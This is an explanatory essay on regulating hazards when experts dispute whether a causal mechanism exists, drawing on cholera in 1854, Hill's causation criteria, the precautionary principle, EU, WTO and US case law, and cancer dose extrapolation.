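# Regulating hazards when experts dispute whether the causal mechanism exists

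## What is a dispute about mechanism, and how does it differ from a dispute about probability?

Regulators of chemicals, medicines, food and new technologies often have to decide what to restrict before the science is finished. Usually their expert advisers agree on what could go wrong and disagree about how often it will. Occasionally the disagreement is more basic. Some experts describe a chain of steps leading from a substance or technology to an injury, and others with similar training reply that no such chain exists. Doctors disagreed in this way about cholera in the 1850s, toxicologists have done so about industrial chemicals, and computer scientists now do so about whether people could lose control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

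A hazard is something that could cause harm, however unlikely. Risk is the likelihood and size of that harm under given conditions, so a drum of acid in a locked storeroom is a serious hazard but a small risk. A causal mechanism is the chain of steps by which a hazard would produce a harm. Toxicologists use the narrower term "mode of action" for the key biological steps between exposure to a substance and its effect.

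In a dispute about mechanism, experts disagree about whether a causal mechanism exists, or whether it operates in the case at hand. A dispute about probability arises when experts accept the mechanism but disagree about how often it leads to harm. For example, two engineers may both understand how a dam bursts, but one puts the yearly chance of failure at one in a thousand and the other at one in a million.

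*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) sorts dangerous activities by whether scientists agree that a risk exists, accept that harm is possible but find its likelihood unclear, or disagree on whether there is any threat. Two examples from the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013), by David Gee, fit the first two categories. By about 1930, scientists knew what damage asbestos caused and how likely it was. In the 1960s, they thought it likely that antibiotics in animal feed would breed resistant infections in people, but could not put a number on the probability.

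A dispute about whether a mechanism exists also differs from ignorance, which for Gee means harm that nobody has yet thought of, such as the ozone hole before 1974. In a mechanism dispute, somebody has described the harm, often in detail, but colleagues are unpersuaded. Such disputes fit awkwardly into decision theory's categories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that decision theorists speak of risk when the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both known, of uncertainty when only the outcomes are known, and of ignorance when the list of outcomes is incomplete. Here the experts disagree about what belongs on the list. The encyclopedia retells Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake, in which one group of scientists holds that iron acetate will save the lake, another that it will recover by itself, and a third that it will die whatever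 anyone does. Each opinion rests on a different account of how the lake works, and no survey of lakes has shown which account to trust.

It is easy to shift from a dispute about mechanism to one about probability without noticing. Druzin and his co-authors, who argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI, count human extinction from AI among the threats whose existence scientists dispute. Yet they write in their abstract that the risk is generally agreed to be above zero and that only its exact probability lacks consensus. If that were so, the dispute would be about probability.

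### Four disagreements that look alike

"The experts disagree about the mechanism" can mean several things, and each calls for different evidence.

The most basic disagreement is over whether any chain of steps leads from the suspected cause to the harm. For example, toxicologists argue about whether inhaled formaldehyde could cause leukaemia without reaching the bone marrow.

Experts may instead accept that the mechanism exists somewhere, such as in rats or cultured cells, but disagree about whether it operates in people at the doses they encounter. The philosopher Alex Broadbent, in *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011), distinguishes showing how A *could* cause B from showing how A *does* cause B. His example is Michael Marmot's research on British civil servants, which linked low rank to poor health. Showing that stress can damage the body gives the link a possible mechanism, but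 it doesn't establish that stress made these civil servants ill. Laboratory studies can also fail to reproduce a real human hazard. A regulator who waited for animal evidence would have cleared arsenic, which causes skin cancer in people. The English medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill noted in *The Environment and Disease* (1965) that nobody had ever produced this effect in another animal.

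Experts can also agree that a substance affects the body but disagree about whether the effect is harmful. If the substance raises the count of some immune cell, they may dispute whether the increase is an injury, an early step towards one, or a routine adjustment by the body. European agencies split over bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, partly on this question. Measuring the cell count more precisely will not settle the dispute, because the parties already agree on the count.

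Finally, experts can agree on all of this and still disagree about how strong the effect is, which is again a dispute about probability. But if the effect is weak, this can easily turn into a dispute about whether it exists. Hill pointed out that smokers died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, but of coronary thrombosis at no more than twice the rate. The first excess is very hard to blame on anything except smoking, while the second could come from diet or lack of exercise.

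### Is existence just one more probability?

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief that evidence revises, and they have a good objection to the whole distinction. "The mechanism exists" is a statement like any other. An expert can give it a probability and carry on. Write M for the claim that the mechanism exists:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(M)\,P(\text{harm}\mid M) + P(\text{not } M)\,P(\text{harm}\mid \text{not } M)$$

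If the harm can occur only through mechanism M, its probability is the probability that M exists multiplied by the probability of harm if M exists. Suppose a believer gives M a probability of 0.9, a sceptic gives it 0.01, and both accept a one in ten chance of harm if M exists. The believer then estimates the risk at 9 percent and the sceptic at 0.1 percent. On this view, a dispute about mechanism is a dispute about probability, with the probability of M as an extra factor in the calculation.

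Scientific bodies already do something close to this. Gee traces how the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change graded the claim that humans are changing the climate, using a scale of stated strengths. The grade rose from "balance of evidence" in 1995 to "very likely" in 2007. So the objection is right that people can still put a number on a disputed mechanism, but a single number leaves out three things that a regulator needs.

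One difference is how the harm would be spread. Suppose a thousand factories each have an independent 1 percent chance of a serious accident. About ten accidents can be expected, and the chance of none is roughly 1 in 23,000. Now suppose the factories all use the same process, and there is a 1 percent chance that it has a hidden flaw that will cause a serious accident at every one of them. The expected number of accidents is still ten, but there is a 99 percent chance of none and a 1 percent chance of a thousand. An insurer can pool the first kind of risk across sites and years, but no one can pool the second, because the same fact determines the outcome at every factory. In the first case, an accident at one factory is little evidence about the others, whereas in the second, an accident traced to the flaw shows that all the factories are at risk.

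The two kinds of dispute also differ in where the probability comes from. The engineers can count dams, but an expert who gives a disputed mechanism a 0.01 chance of existing has to rely on arguments, because nobody can count the worlds in which it exists and those in which it doesn't. There may never be a run of similar cases on which to score the estimate. The philosopher David Resnik, whose view the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, proposes asking whether a threat is *plausible*, which depends on scientific arguments for it, such as its coherence, its explanatory power or its analogy with known cases. He allows that a threat may be plausible even to someone who thinks it all but impossible. A Bayesian can fairly reply that "all but impossible" is just a small probability, but the regulator still has to examine the arguments behind that probability to judge how far to rely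 on it.

The remaining trouble concerns evidence. Bayes' rule in its odds form reads:

$$\frac{P(M\mid E)}{P(\text{not }M\mid E)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not }M)}\times\frac{P(E\mid M)}{P(E\mid \text{not }M)}$$

The final fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence E if M is true, divided by its probability if M is false. People who start with very different probabilities for M will converge as evidence builds up, provided that they agree on this ratio. In a mechanism dispute they often don't, because each side uses its own picture of how the world works to predict what the evidence should look like.

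### Cholera in London, 1854

Most official doctors in Victorian England blamed epidemics on miasma, the foul vapour of rotting matter. They thought some unknown "ferment" in the air acted on this vapour. John Snow, a London physician, thought cholera had a specific agent, probably alive. In his view, people swallowed it in water or food contaminated with sewage, it multiplied in the gut, and it left the body in the patient's stools.

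When cholera returned in 1854, the General Board of Health, the national health authority, set up a scientific committee of five eminent physicians. *A Rivalry of Foulness* (Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues, 1998) reconstructs the committee's work, which was thorough enough that the appendix alone ran to 352 pages. The committee's chemist drew air from hospital wards through distilled water and found tiny organisms, then called vibriones, only in the air of a full cholera ward. Its microscopist, Arthur Hassall, found them swarming in every drop of every stool sample from cholera patients. He had very likely seen the cause of cholera, almost thirty years before Robert Koch made it widely known. But Hassall took the organisms for a by-product, because a gut with cholera was an ideal place for them to breed. Filippo Pacini saw the same thing in Florence that year and concluded that the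 organisms were the cause. Hassall's theory led him to expect the swarms whether or not they caused the disease, so for him the likelihood ratio was close to one.

Maps did not settle the dispute either. Snow's map shows cholera deaths clustered around a water pump in Broad Street. Edmund Parkes, a respected authority on cholera, saw the deaths thinning out in a rough circle, as they would around a source of bad air. He added that any outbreak would have had a pump nearby, because London had so many. In *Map-making and myth-making in Broad Street*, Brody, Rip and colleagues (2000) compare Snow's map with the more detailed official ones and conclude that maps tended to confirm whatever theory the investigator already held. This was true of Snow too, who had worked out his theory years before he drew any map.

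The committee rejected Snow's account of the pump. It found no proof that the well was contaminated, and there was none at the time. In the spring of 1855, a local inquiry discovered that decayed brickwork let fluid from a house drain seep into the well. A mother in that house had washed the nappies of a dying infant and emptied the water into the drain.

Yet the parish authorities acted before the dispute was settled. Snow presented his findings to them on 7 September 1854, and they had the pump's handle removed the next day. A parish committee later agreed that the pump was the source but still did not endorse his theory of the disease. Removing the handle was cheap, but it probably saved few lives, because the outbreak was already fading and many residents had fled.

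People who disagree about a mechanism can agree on a measure only as long as both theories recommend it. Everyone wanted cleaner water, and John Sutherland, the Board's chief inspector, wrote that if impure water was dangerous, how it acted was of "very secondary importance" in practice. Paneth and colleagues rightly disagree, because officials who believed in miasma spent heavily on spreading lime in the streets to counter vapours and did not arrange to isolate patients or nurse them in ways that would limit the spread.

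### Inferring a cause without a mechanism

Hill's 1965 lecture is still the usual starting point for deciding how much of a mechanism is needed before concluding that A causes B. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* (2024) still cites it. Hill listed nine features to weigh before treating an association as causal, among them its strength, its consistency across studies and whether a larger dose brings more disease. The sixth is plausibility, meaning whether the supposed cause makes biological sense. Hill said plausibility helps but is a feature "we cannot demand", because what seems plausible depends on the biology of the day. He recalled a nineteenth-century essayist who thought it absurd to blame typhus on the vermin found on the sick, although lice do carry the disease.

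Hill's best case is a nickel refinery in South Wales with about a thousand workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, sixteen of them died of lung cancer, when about one death would have been expected, and eleven died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when the expected number was a fraction of one. All the excess deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes. Although nobody had identified the agent, Hill doubted that anyone would hesitate to call this a grave industrial hazard.

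Hill's seventh feature, coherence, matters a great deal in a dispute about mechanism, but it is often overlooked in favour of the sixth, plausibility. Hill said that a causal interpretation should not seriously conflict with what is already known about the disease. Such a conflict can be a strong objection, whereas being unable to see how the cause would work is a weak one. Sceptics often start by saying they can't see how it would work, then argue as if they had shown that known facts rule it out.

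Hill also considered mechanisms. According to *Protocol: a systematic review+* (2025), a plan for a review of the evidence on face masks, he would not treat his own successful trial of the antibiotic streptomycin as proof that the drug worked, because bacteria were known to develop resistance to it.

The Russo–Williamson thesis, proposed by the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson in 2007, holds that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires both evidence that the cause and effect are correlated and evidence of a mechanism that explains the correlation. They cite Ignaz Semmelweis, who found in Vienna that childbed fever fell when medical students disinfected their hands. His colleagues did not accept that contamination caused the fever until germ theory supplied the mechanism.

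Broadbent asks whether this describes what the doctors did or what they ought to have done. If it only describes what they did, they may have been wrong. Reading it as a standard is very hard to accept, because it implies that without germ theory we would still be right to dismiss Semmelweis today, however many hospitals had confirmed that disinfection saved lives. Semmelweis was right about disinfecting hands even though he wrongly believed that decaying animal matter entered the blood and corrupted it. Broadbent treats Snow as a parallel case of a sound conclusion with a faulty mechanism. That seems less secure, since on the account of Paneth and colleagues Snow was right about the living agent, the route through the mouth and the incubation period, and used this understanding of the disease to decide where to look.

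Part of the disagreement comes from loose wording. Illari, in *Mechanistic evidence* (2011), finds the thesis ambiguous in several ways, including how much evidence of a mechanism it requires. If it requires the steps to be spelled out, Semmelweis and the nickel refinery both count against it. If it requires only reason to think that *some* mechanism is at work, a strong and repeated association may provide much of that reason, and little disagreement remains. It would also be a mistake to let a story alone satisfy the requirement. Buis and van Roosmalen, in *Turtles all the way down* (2021), observe that many researchers describe a possible mechanism at length, assuming that having one reflects well on the quality of their findings.

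Snow, Semmelweis and Hill could study people who had already fallen ill, so they could measure an association before anyone had explained it. A regulator may have no such cases. If the feared harm has never happened, there is no association to measure, and the regulator must rely almost entirely on the argument about the causal steps. Hill's tolerance for missing mechanisms therefore can't simply be applied to such hazards, though his advice about when to act can be, at least partly. He thought slight evidence was enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, since little is lost if the suspicion proves wrong, but wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or a fuel they liked.

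### Real disputes and manufactured ones

Some disputes about mechanism exist because someone funds them. By 1964 the advisers to the US Surgeon General had 29 retrospective and 7 prospective studies linking smoking to lung cancer. Among the British doctors whom Hill and Richard Doll followed, yearly deaths from the disease were 0.07 per thousand in non-smokers and 2.27 per thousand in those who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day. Gee estimates that it still took more than forty years, from the 1940s to the 1980s, to turn this knowledge into protection, against sustained opposition from economic and political interests.

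The tobacco companies exploited a real uncertainty. Tobacco smoke contains some 4,000 chemicals, and after decades of research scientists still largely did not know the exact process by which some smokers get cancer and others do not. The companies could truthfully say that science had not explained *how* smoking causes cancer, and they offered this as a reason to doubt *that* it does. Public relations firms working for the industry also took over the phrase "sound science", which came to mean science that supported the industry's position.

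A regulator can ask the doubters what else would explain the facts. Hill had no patience with the "armchair critic" who said that some unknown feature of smokers' lives might be to blame but never named one. Such a feature would have to follow smoking, and the amount smoked, so closely that it should have been easy to find. Doubters with a serious case can also name a crux, a question whose answer would change the mind of at least one side. Snow had several. For example, the workers at a brewery near the Broad Street pump escaped the cholera. This would have counted heavily against his theory if they had drunk the pump's water, but they had their own supply.

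This test can identify a weak argument, but it can't show that the people making it are dishonest. The Board of Health's physicians were sincere, even though their theory could fit almost any pattern of deaths. Showing that a dispute was manufactured also requires evidence about money and control. Makers of leaded petrol had a near monopoly on research into its dangers from 1925 until the 1970s, so regulators had to rely mostly on what the industry chose to study. Gee also cites work in several fields, including tobacco and pharmaceuticals, in which a study's findings tended to vary with who funded it, though he says the reason is unclear.

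Gee wants more precaution and puts corporate opposition first among the obstacles to it, so his cases are one-sided. A scientist employed by a company with a product to defend can still be right, so it is more informative to ask whether competent people with nothing to gain from the dispute still disagree. By the mid-1960s such people had largely stopped disagreeing about smoking and lung cancer, whereas in 1854 the medical profession was divided over cholera.

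## What does the law let a regulator do before a mechanism is proved?

A regulator who restricts a product while experts still disagree about its mechanism can expect the manufacturer to sue. Judges must then decide how much evidence the regulator needed, though they can seldom tell which experts are right. Many legal systems apply some version of the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty does not by itself justify delaying protection. Some versions plainly cover doubt about whether a cause produces the harm at all, but a lawyer could argue that others cover only doubt about how severe the harm will be.

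### Three wordings of the principle

*The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), a research paper for the European Parliament, traces the principle to German work on air pollution law in the 1970s, where it was called the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle. It reached international politics through efforts to protect the North Sea. In 1987 ministers from the surrounding countries declared that protecting the sea might require controls on the most dangerous substances "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence". This wording covers doubt about cause and effect, but it leaves open how far short of "absolutely clear" the evidence may fall, and it applies only to substances that people already regard as very dangerous.

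In 1990 the ministers went further and promised to act against substances that are persistent, toxic and liable to build up in living things, even where no scientific evidence proves a causal link between emissions and effects. Chemists can measure those three properties in a laboratory, so a government could act on what it knew about the substance without establishing whether a given discharge was harming the sea.

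Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 United Nations conference on environment and development, is the most widely quoted version of the precautionary principle. It says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It does not mention causation. Read broadly, it treats doubt about a mechanism as one kind of missing certainty. But it can also be read more narrowly as requiring a threat first, and an expert who rejects the mechanism will say that there isn't one. The lawyer Mark Geistfeld pointed out in *Implementing the Precautionary Principle* (2001) that Principle 15 rules out one excuse for inaction but gives regulators no guidance on how to take uncertainty into account.

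The Wingspread Statement of January 1998 is the most demanding of the three. A group of scientists, lawyers, philosophers and environmental campaigners wrote it at a conference centre in Wisconsin, and it has no legal force. It calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It does not require the threatened damage to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective. It also says that measures *should* be taken, and that whoever proposes the activity should bear the burden of proof. But the words "some" and "fully" suggest that its drafters expected the causal link to be at least partly established.

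Bourguignon places such texts on a scale. On a minimal interpretation, uncertainty does not justify inaction. On a median one, it justifies action even if nobody has fully established the link between cause and effect. On a maximal one, it *requires* legislation until somebody proves that there is no hazard. Rio is minimal and the 1987 declaration is close to median. Wingspread's wording about causes is median, but its burden of proof leans towards the maximal.

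### The European Commission's conditions

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 made the precautionary principle a basis of European environmental policy without defining it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) tried to clarify its meaning, partly to stop governments from passing off trade protection as precaution.

The Commission sets two preconditions. Somebody must have identified a potentially harmful effect, and a scientific evaluation must have failed to determine the risk with enough certainty. The scientists should attempt all four steps of a normal risk assessment, which are to identify the hazard, describe how its effects vary with dose, estimate people's exposure, and combine these into a statement of risk. They should report any step they cannot complete. The Commission says that missing proof of a cause-effect relationship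 "should not be used to justify inaction", and neither should a missing dose-response curve or a missing probability.

The Commission also explains why disputes over whether a mechanism exists need separate treatment. Risk assessors handle ordinary uncertainty by assuming that what harms an animal may harm a person, and by setting acceptable daily intakes well below the doses that seem safe. Both methods require a known effect. If experts only suspect that a substance causes a disease, there may be no dose to divide by a safety factor. The Commission leaves these cases to political decision-makers, who must judge what level of risk society will accept.

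The Commission says decision-makers should also take account of the views of scientists in the minority, provided that their "credibility and reputation" are recognised. It does not say who must recognise them. This is a problem in a dispute over a mechanism, because the majority may regard belief in the mechanism as itself a reason to doubt a scientist's judgement.

Any measure must meet six conditions:

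- It is proportionate to the level of protection that the authorities have chosen.
- It treats comparable situations alike.
- It is consistent with measures in similar fields where the data are complete.
- It rests on an examination of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting.
- It is open to review as the science develops.
- It can assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

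The last two conditions describe a provisional measure, meaning a restriction adopted with a duty to review it and seek evidence. The Commission ties a measure's duration to the state of the science, so a provisional ban can last for as long as the data stay inconclusive and the risk seems too high. A regulator can also respond by paying for research, warning the public or deciding to do nothing.

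### From British beef to animal antibiotics

European courts had already begun to define the principle. In March 1996 the Commission banned exports of British beef after the British government's advisers linked BSE, or "mad cow disease", to a new fatal brain disease in people. Nobody had proved that the infection could cross from cattle to humans. The British government and the National Farmers' Union challenged the ban and lost in May 1998. The Court of Justice held that where there is uncertainty about the "existence or extent" of risks to human health, the European institutions may take protective measures without waiting for the reality and seriousness of those risks to become fully apparent. Because this rule covers uncertainty about whether a risk exists at all, it applies to disputes about mechanism. But the case concerned an emergency, and the court did not set a minimum level of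 evidence.

The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, took up that question in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council of the European Union* (2002). Pfizer was the world's only maker of virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers had for decades added to feed in small doses to make pigs and poultry grow faster. Doctors used or hoped to use related drugs of the streptogramin family, though not virginiamycin itself. One of these drugs, Synercid, looked like a last resort against hospital infections that no longer responded to the antibiotic vancomycin. The fear was that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to virginiamycin, and that the resistance would spread to people and make the related drugs useless.

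The parties disputed only part of this chain.

| Step | Evidence in 1998 | Pfizer's position |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria in treated animals become resistant | Broad scientific agreement | Offered no specific argument against it |
| The same bacteria also resist related human drugs | Danish laboratory findings | Accepted as possible |
| The bacteria pass to people through meat, water or dung | A few food and stool samples | Disputed |
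| They settle in the human gut, or pass resistance genes to bacteria there | A shared gene, a test-tube experiment and a study in rats | Disputed |
| Infections become harder to treat | Spreading resistance to other antibiotics | Denied that health would suffer |

Denmark banned virginiamycin in January 1998 after its veterinary laboratory found a resistance gene, satA, both in animal bacteria and in bacteria that had infected hospital patients in France. The Commission asked its Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition for advice, and the committee found the evidence unconvincing. It noted that only a minority of the animal strains carried satA, compared with a much larger share of the resistant human ones. This might be due to small samples, or the resistance in animals might be mostly of a built-in kind that passes less easily between bacteria. A test-tube experiment on gene transfer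 had used a single strain as both donor and recipient, chosen because it exchanges genes readily, so it showed at best the highest rate one could expect. The committee also noted that France and the United States had allowed streptogramins both on farms and in hospitals, and the human drug had kept working.

The committee concluded in July 1998 that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. It shared the general concern about a pool of resistance genes in livestock, but said a full risk assessment required figures on how much resistance was transferred. When Denmark then sent a new study in which the resistance gene had moved between bacteria in the guts of live rats, the committee replied that it provided no new information.

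The Council, which represents the member states' governments, nevertheless banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics from feed in December 1998, with a review due within two years. Pfizer asked the court to suspend the ban while its case was pending. The court's president refused because, according to the court's press notice of June 1999, economic interests could not outweigh the need to protect public health.

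### Uncertain or merely hypothetical?

Pfizer argued that the institutions had to show that the harm was probable, and that otherwise they were demanding proof of zero risk, a standard no product can meet. The court agreed that regulators may not aim at zero risk. It also held that a preventive measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture" (English wording quoted in Segnana 2002, *The Precautionary Principle*). But it did not require conclusive evidence that the risk was real, only that the data available at the time adequately supported the suspicion.

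The court's test is a plausibility threshold, the minimum scientific support a suspected harm needs before precautionary action is allowed. The court did not quantify it. It defined risk as a function of the probability of harm, but accepted an assessment whose most important step, according to the expert committee, could not yet be measured. Identifying a hazard was not enough. Pfizer conceded that virginiamycin was a hazard, and the Council agreed that this alone would not have justified a ban, because every modern medicine is a hazard in that sense.

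The suspicion about virginiamycin passed the test because the early steps were well established and some observation or experiment supported each disputed step. Both sides agreed that nobody had shown resistance passing from animals to people and doing harm, but Pfizer admitted that nobody could definitively exclude the transfer. Experts also told the court that resistance is almost irreversible once it has spread, which counted in favour of acting early. The court would presumably have dismissed the suspicion as conjecture if no observation or experiment had supported the critical step, but it didn't specify how many steps can rest on theory.

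The institutions did have to show that their scientific assessment was as thorough as the circumstances allowed and gave them an objective basis for concluding that there was a risk. They could depart from the committee's conclusions if they gave reasons of at least equal scientific quality. The Council's lawyer had argued at the hearing that nothing the committee wrote could influence the Council. The court rejected that, and pointed out that the Council had relied mainly on parts of the committee's analysis. But the court also said that "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority", and it treated the decision as political because the experts answered to no electorate.

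Segnana thinks it right to combine strict rules on gathering the science with wide discretion in acting on it. The court would overturn the institutions' assessment only for a manifest error or an abuse of power, and it was lenient even about procedure. It found that the committee's one-line dismissal of the rat study was not a proper scientific opinion, because it gave no reasons. Normally the institutions would have had to obtain a proper opinion, but the court excused them because it considered them already well informed. On the same day, in *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), it upheld the ban on another antibiotic, bacitracin zinc, even though nobody had asked the committee about it. The institutions had reasoned from what they knew of similar drugs.

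Regulators may choose between competing scientific views, but a court may annul their decision if they or their advisers overlook a fact that bears on the mechanism. In 2022 the General Court annulled the EU's classification of titanium dioxide powder as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled. The expert committee had relied on a study in rats, and had used the density of single particles to judge whether the animals' lungs had simply been overloaded. It had ignored that the particles form clumps, which are less dense and so fill more of the lung. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025.

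*Pfizer* and the BSE rulings allow institutions to act. Two months after *Pfizer*, in the *Artegodan* case about slimming drugs, the same court described precaution as a general principle "requiring" authorities to take appropriate measures against specific potential risks. The Commission had withdrawn the drugs from sale, but according to the Court of First Instance's press release, it had no power to do so and in any case had not met the conditions for withdrawal. In the 2019 *Blaise* case on pesticides, the subject of the article *Fact or Fiction*, the Court of Justice held that EU legislators must themselves respect the principle when they write the rules. So European law imposes a duty, but it leaves authorities so much freedom to decide which risks are unacceptable that a citizen would struggle to force a particular ban.

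### Trade law and the hormone dispute

A ban that a European court upholds may still break the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement) covers measures that protect people, animals and plants from pests, diseases and unsafe food. Such measures must normally rest on scientific principles and a risk assessment. Under the exception in Article 5.7, a country may act provisionally on the information it has where "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient", provided it seeks the missing evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

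The leading dispute concerned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, which the EU had banned and the United States and Canada wanted to sell. In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against the EU. As Geistfeld explains, it held that a country cannot meet the agreement's requirements merely by invoking the precautionary principle, because it needs a scientific basis for concluding that the activity threatens health. The EU lost because it had evidence that the hormones could cause cancer in general but had not assessed whether residues in meat from treated cattle did so. The philosopher Alex Broadbent draws the same distinction between showing that something *could* cause harm and showing that it *does*.

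The ruling was otherwise generous to governments. The lower panel had wanted risk assessments to be quantitative and to show some minimum degree of risk, and the Appellate Body rejected both demands. It also accepted that a government may follow a minority opinion if it comes from "qualified and respected sources". But it ruled that governments may not rely on the purely theoretical uncertainty that always remains because science can never show that a substance will never do harm. The European court made a similar distinction four years later between uncertain and hypothetical risk.

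The EU had not relied on Article 5.7 in the hormone case, and the article fits disputes about mechanisms less well than it appears to. In a 2003 dispute over Japanese restrictions on American apples, the Appellate Body held that insufficient evidence triggers the article, but scientific uncertainty does not. Experts may have plenty of studies and still disagree about what they mean, as physicians did about cholera in 1854. A government in that position has to produce a risk assessment that reasonably supports its measure, though the assessment can differ from the one most experts would have written.

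### Two American tests

The United States has no general precautionary principle, so a regulator's power to act before a mechanism is proved depends largely on the wording of each statute. The two leading cases, decided four years apart, set very different tests.

*Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976) concerned leaded petrol. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and in 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut the lead content in stages. Everyone agreed that lead is poisonous, but the manufacturers disputed whether exhausts added a significant amount to people's blood, given how much lead they also took in from food, water and old paint. The EPA suspected that people inhaled lead from exhausts and that children also swallowed it in dust, but it could not trace any particular person's harm to petrol.

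The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the rule by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that to endanger someone is to threaten harm, so the agency need not wait for harm to occur. Danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of grave harm can count as much as a large chance of slight harm. He wrote that where a statute is precautionary and the evidence is at the frontiers of knowledge, "we will not demand rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". The agency could draw conclusions from suspected relationships and imperfect data as long as its reasoning was rational. Congress endorsed this approach in 1977, when it changed the test in several parts of the Act to whether pollution "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

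The Supreme Court decided the *Benzene* case in 1980. Benzene causes leukaemia in workers who breathe a lot of it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1, although it had little evidence of harm at or below 10. It relied on the assumption that no level of exposure to a carcinogen is safe. This is a default assumption, an answer that a regulator uses for an unsettled scientific question until evidence displaces it.

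The Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, held that OSHA must first show that a workplace more likely than not presents a "significant risk". He wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour significant. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting for four justices, objected that the agency would be helpless where scientists could not yet quantify the risk.

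Marshall's worry is especially serious when the mechanism is in dispute. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a mechanism exists, and that if it does, it will kill one exposed worker in a hundred. On average, each worker faces a one in 500 chance of death, which is worse than Stevens's example of a significant risk. But the chance that any risk exists is only 20 percent, far short of more likely than not. A regulator could act on the average under the *Ethyl* approach, but not under a literal reading of *Benzene*.

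But Stevens said that OSHA did not need anything close to scientific certainty, and could use cautious assumptions if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them. An agency might therefore be able to assume that the disputed mechanism exists and calculate the risk from that assumption. OSHA instead prepared numerical risk estimates, and in 1987 it reissued the limit of 1 part per million.

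Two later Supreme Court rulings affect how judges will apply these tests. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means, without deferring to the agency. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about environmental reviews, it told them to defer substantially to an agency's factual judgements. An agency that acts on a disputed mechanism is therefore more vulnerable to legal challenge over its interpretation of "endanger" or "significant" than over its reading of the studies.

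### Who has to prove what

Consumers in Europe must ordinarily show that a product is dangerous. For goods that need approval before sale, such as medicines, pesticides and food additives, the producer must show safety. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of EU policy, adds that authorities taking precautionary action may shift the burden of proof to a producer, but only case by case. When someone challenges a regulator's decision, the burden of proof and the threshold for meeting it depend on the legal system.

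| System | Who must show what | Threshold | Is action permitted or required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (*Pfizer*) | The institutions must show a thorough assessment and an objective scientific basis | Available data adequately support the risk | Permitted, within a general duty to protect health |
| WTO (SPS Agreement) | The complaining country must first make a case against the measure | A risk assessment reasonably supports it, or evidence is too scarce for one | Permitted; under Article 5.7, research and review are required |
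| US Clean Air Act (*Ethyl*) | The EPA must justify its conclusion rationally | Danger, judged by probability and severity together | Permitted for fuel additives; required in some other parts of the Act once the EPA finds danger |
| US workplace law (*Benzene*) | OSHA must produce substantial evidence | A significant risk is more likely than not | OSHA chooses what to regulate, but must then protect workers as far as feasible |

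American law also limits an agency's freedom to do nothing. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), a case about greenhouse gases from cars, the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not decline to decide merely because some uncertainty remained. It would have to say that the uncertainty was too profound for it to form a reasoned judgement.

The virginiamycin evidence would probably have fared differently under each test. A judge following *Ethyl* could have upheld the ban, because the feared loss of a last-resort drug was grave and the agency's reasoning was rational. Under Article 5.7, the ban's built-in review and the research then under way would have counted in its favour, as would the committee's statement that the evidence was too limited for a full assessment. That statement would have been very damaging under *Benzene*, because an agency can hardly show that a significant risk is more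 likely than not when its own advisers say that nobody can yet measure the critical step. The agency would have had to find reputable scientists willing to support the assumption that resistance passes to people. The Commission and the WTO's Appellate Body likewise allow for minority opinion only when it comes from scientists of good standing. Under all three, a regulator may therefore have to defend its experts' reputations as well as their evidence.

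## How have chemical regulators acted when the mechanism was disputed?

When a mechanism is disputed, chemical regulators usually start from a default assumption, which determines the outcome whenever the evidence is inconclusive. The best-known default, which was behind the *Benzene* case, is that no dose of a carcinogen is entirely safe.

### A straight line to zero

A cancer study in rats typically uses about fifty animals at each dose. That can be enough to detect a chemical that causes tumours in one animal in ten, but it is far too few to detect one that causes them in one in 100,000, a risk that would mean 500 cases in a country of 50 million people. Toxicologists therefore give the animals much higher doses than people receive and estimate the effects at lower doses, where they have no data.

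The estimated cancer risk at low doses depends on the chemical's mode of action, meaning how it causes cancer. If it damages DNA directly, a single molecule could in principle start a tumour, so a hundredth of the dose should carry about a hundredth of the risk, and only a zero dose should carry none. But some chemicals cause cancer only by killing so many cells that the survivors must multiply to replace them, which gives copying errors more chances to occur. A dose too small to kill cells should then cause no cancer, which suggests a threshold.

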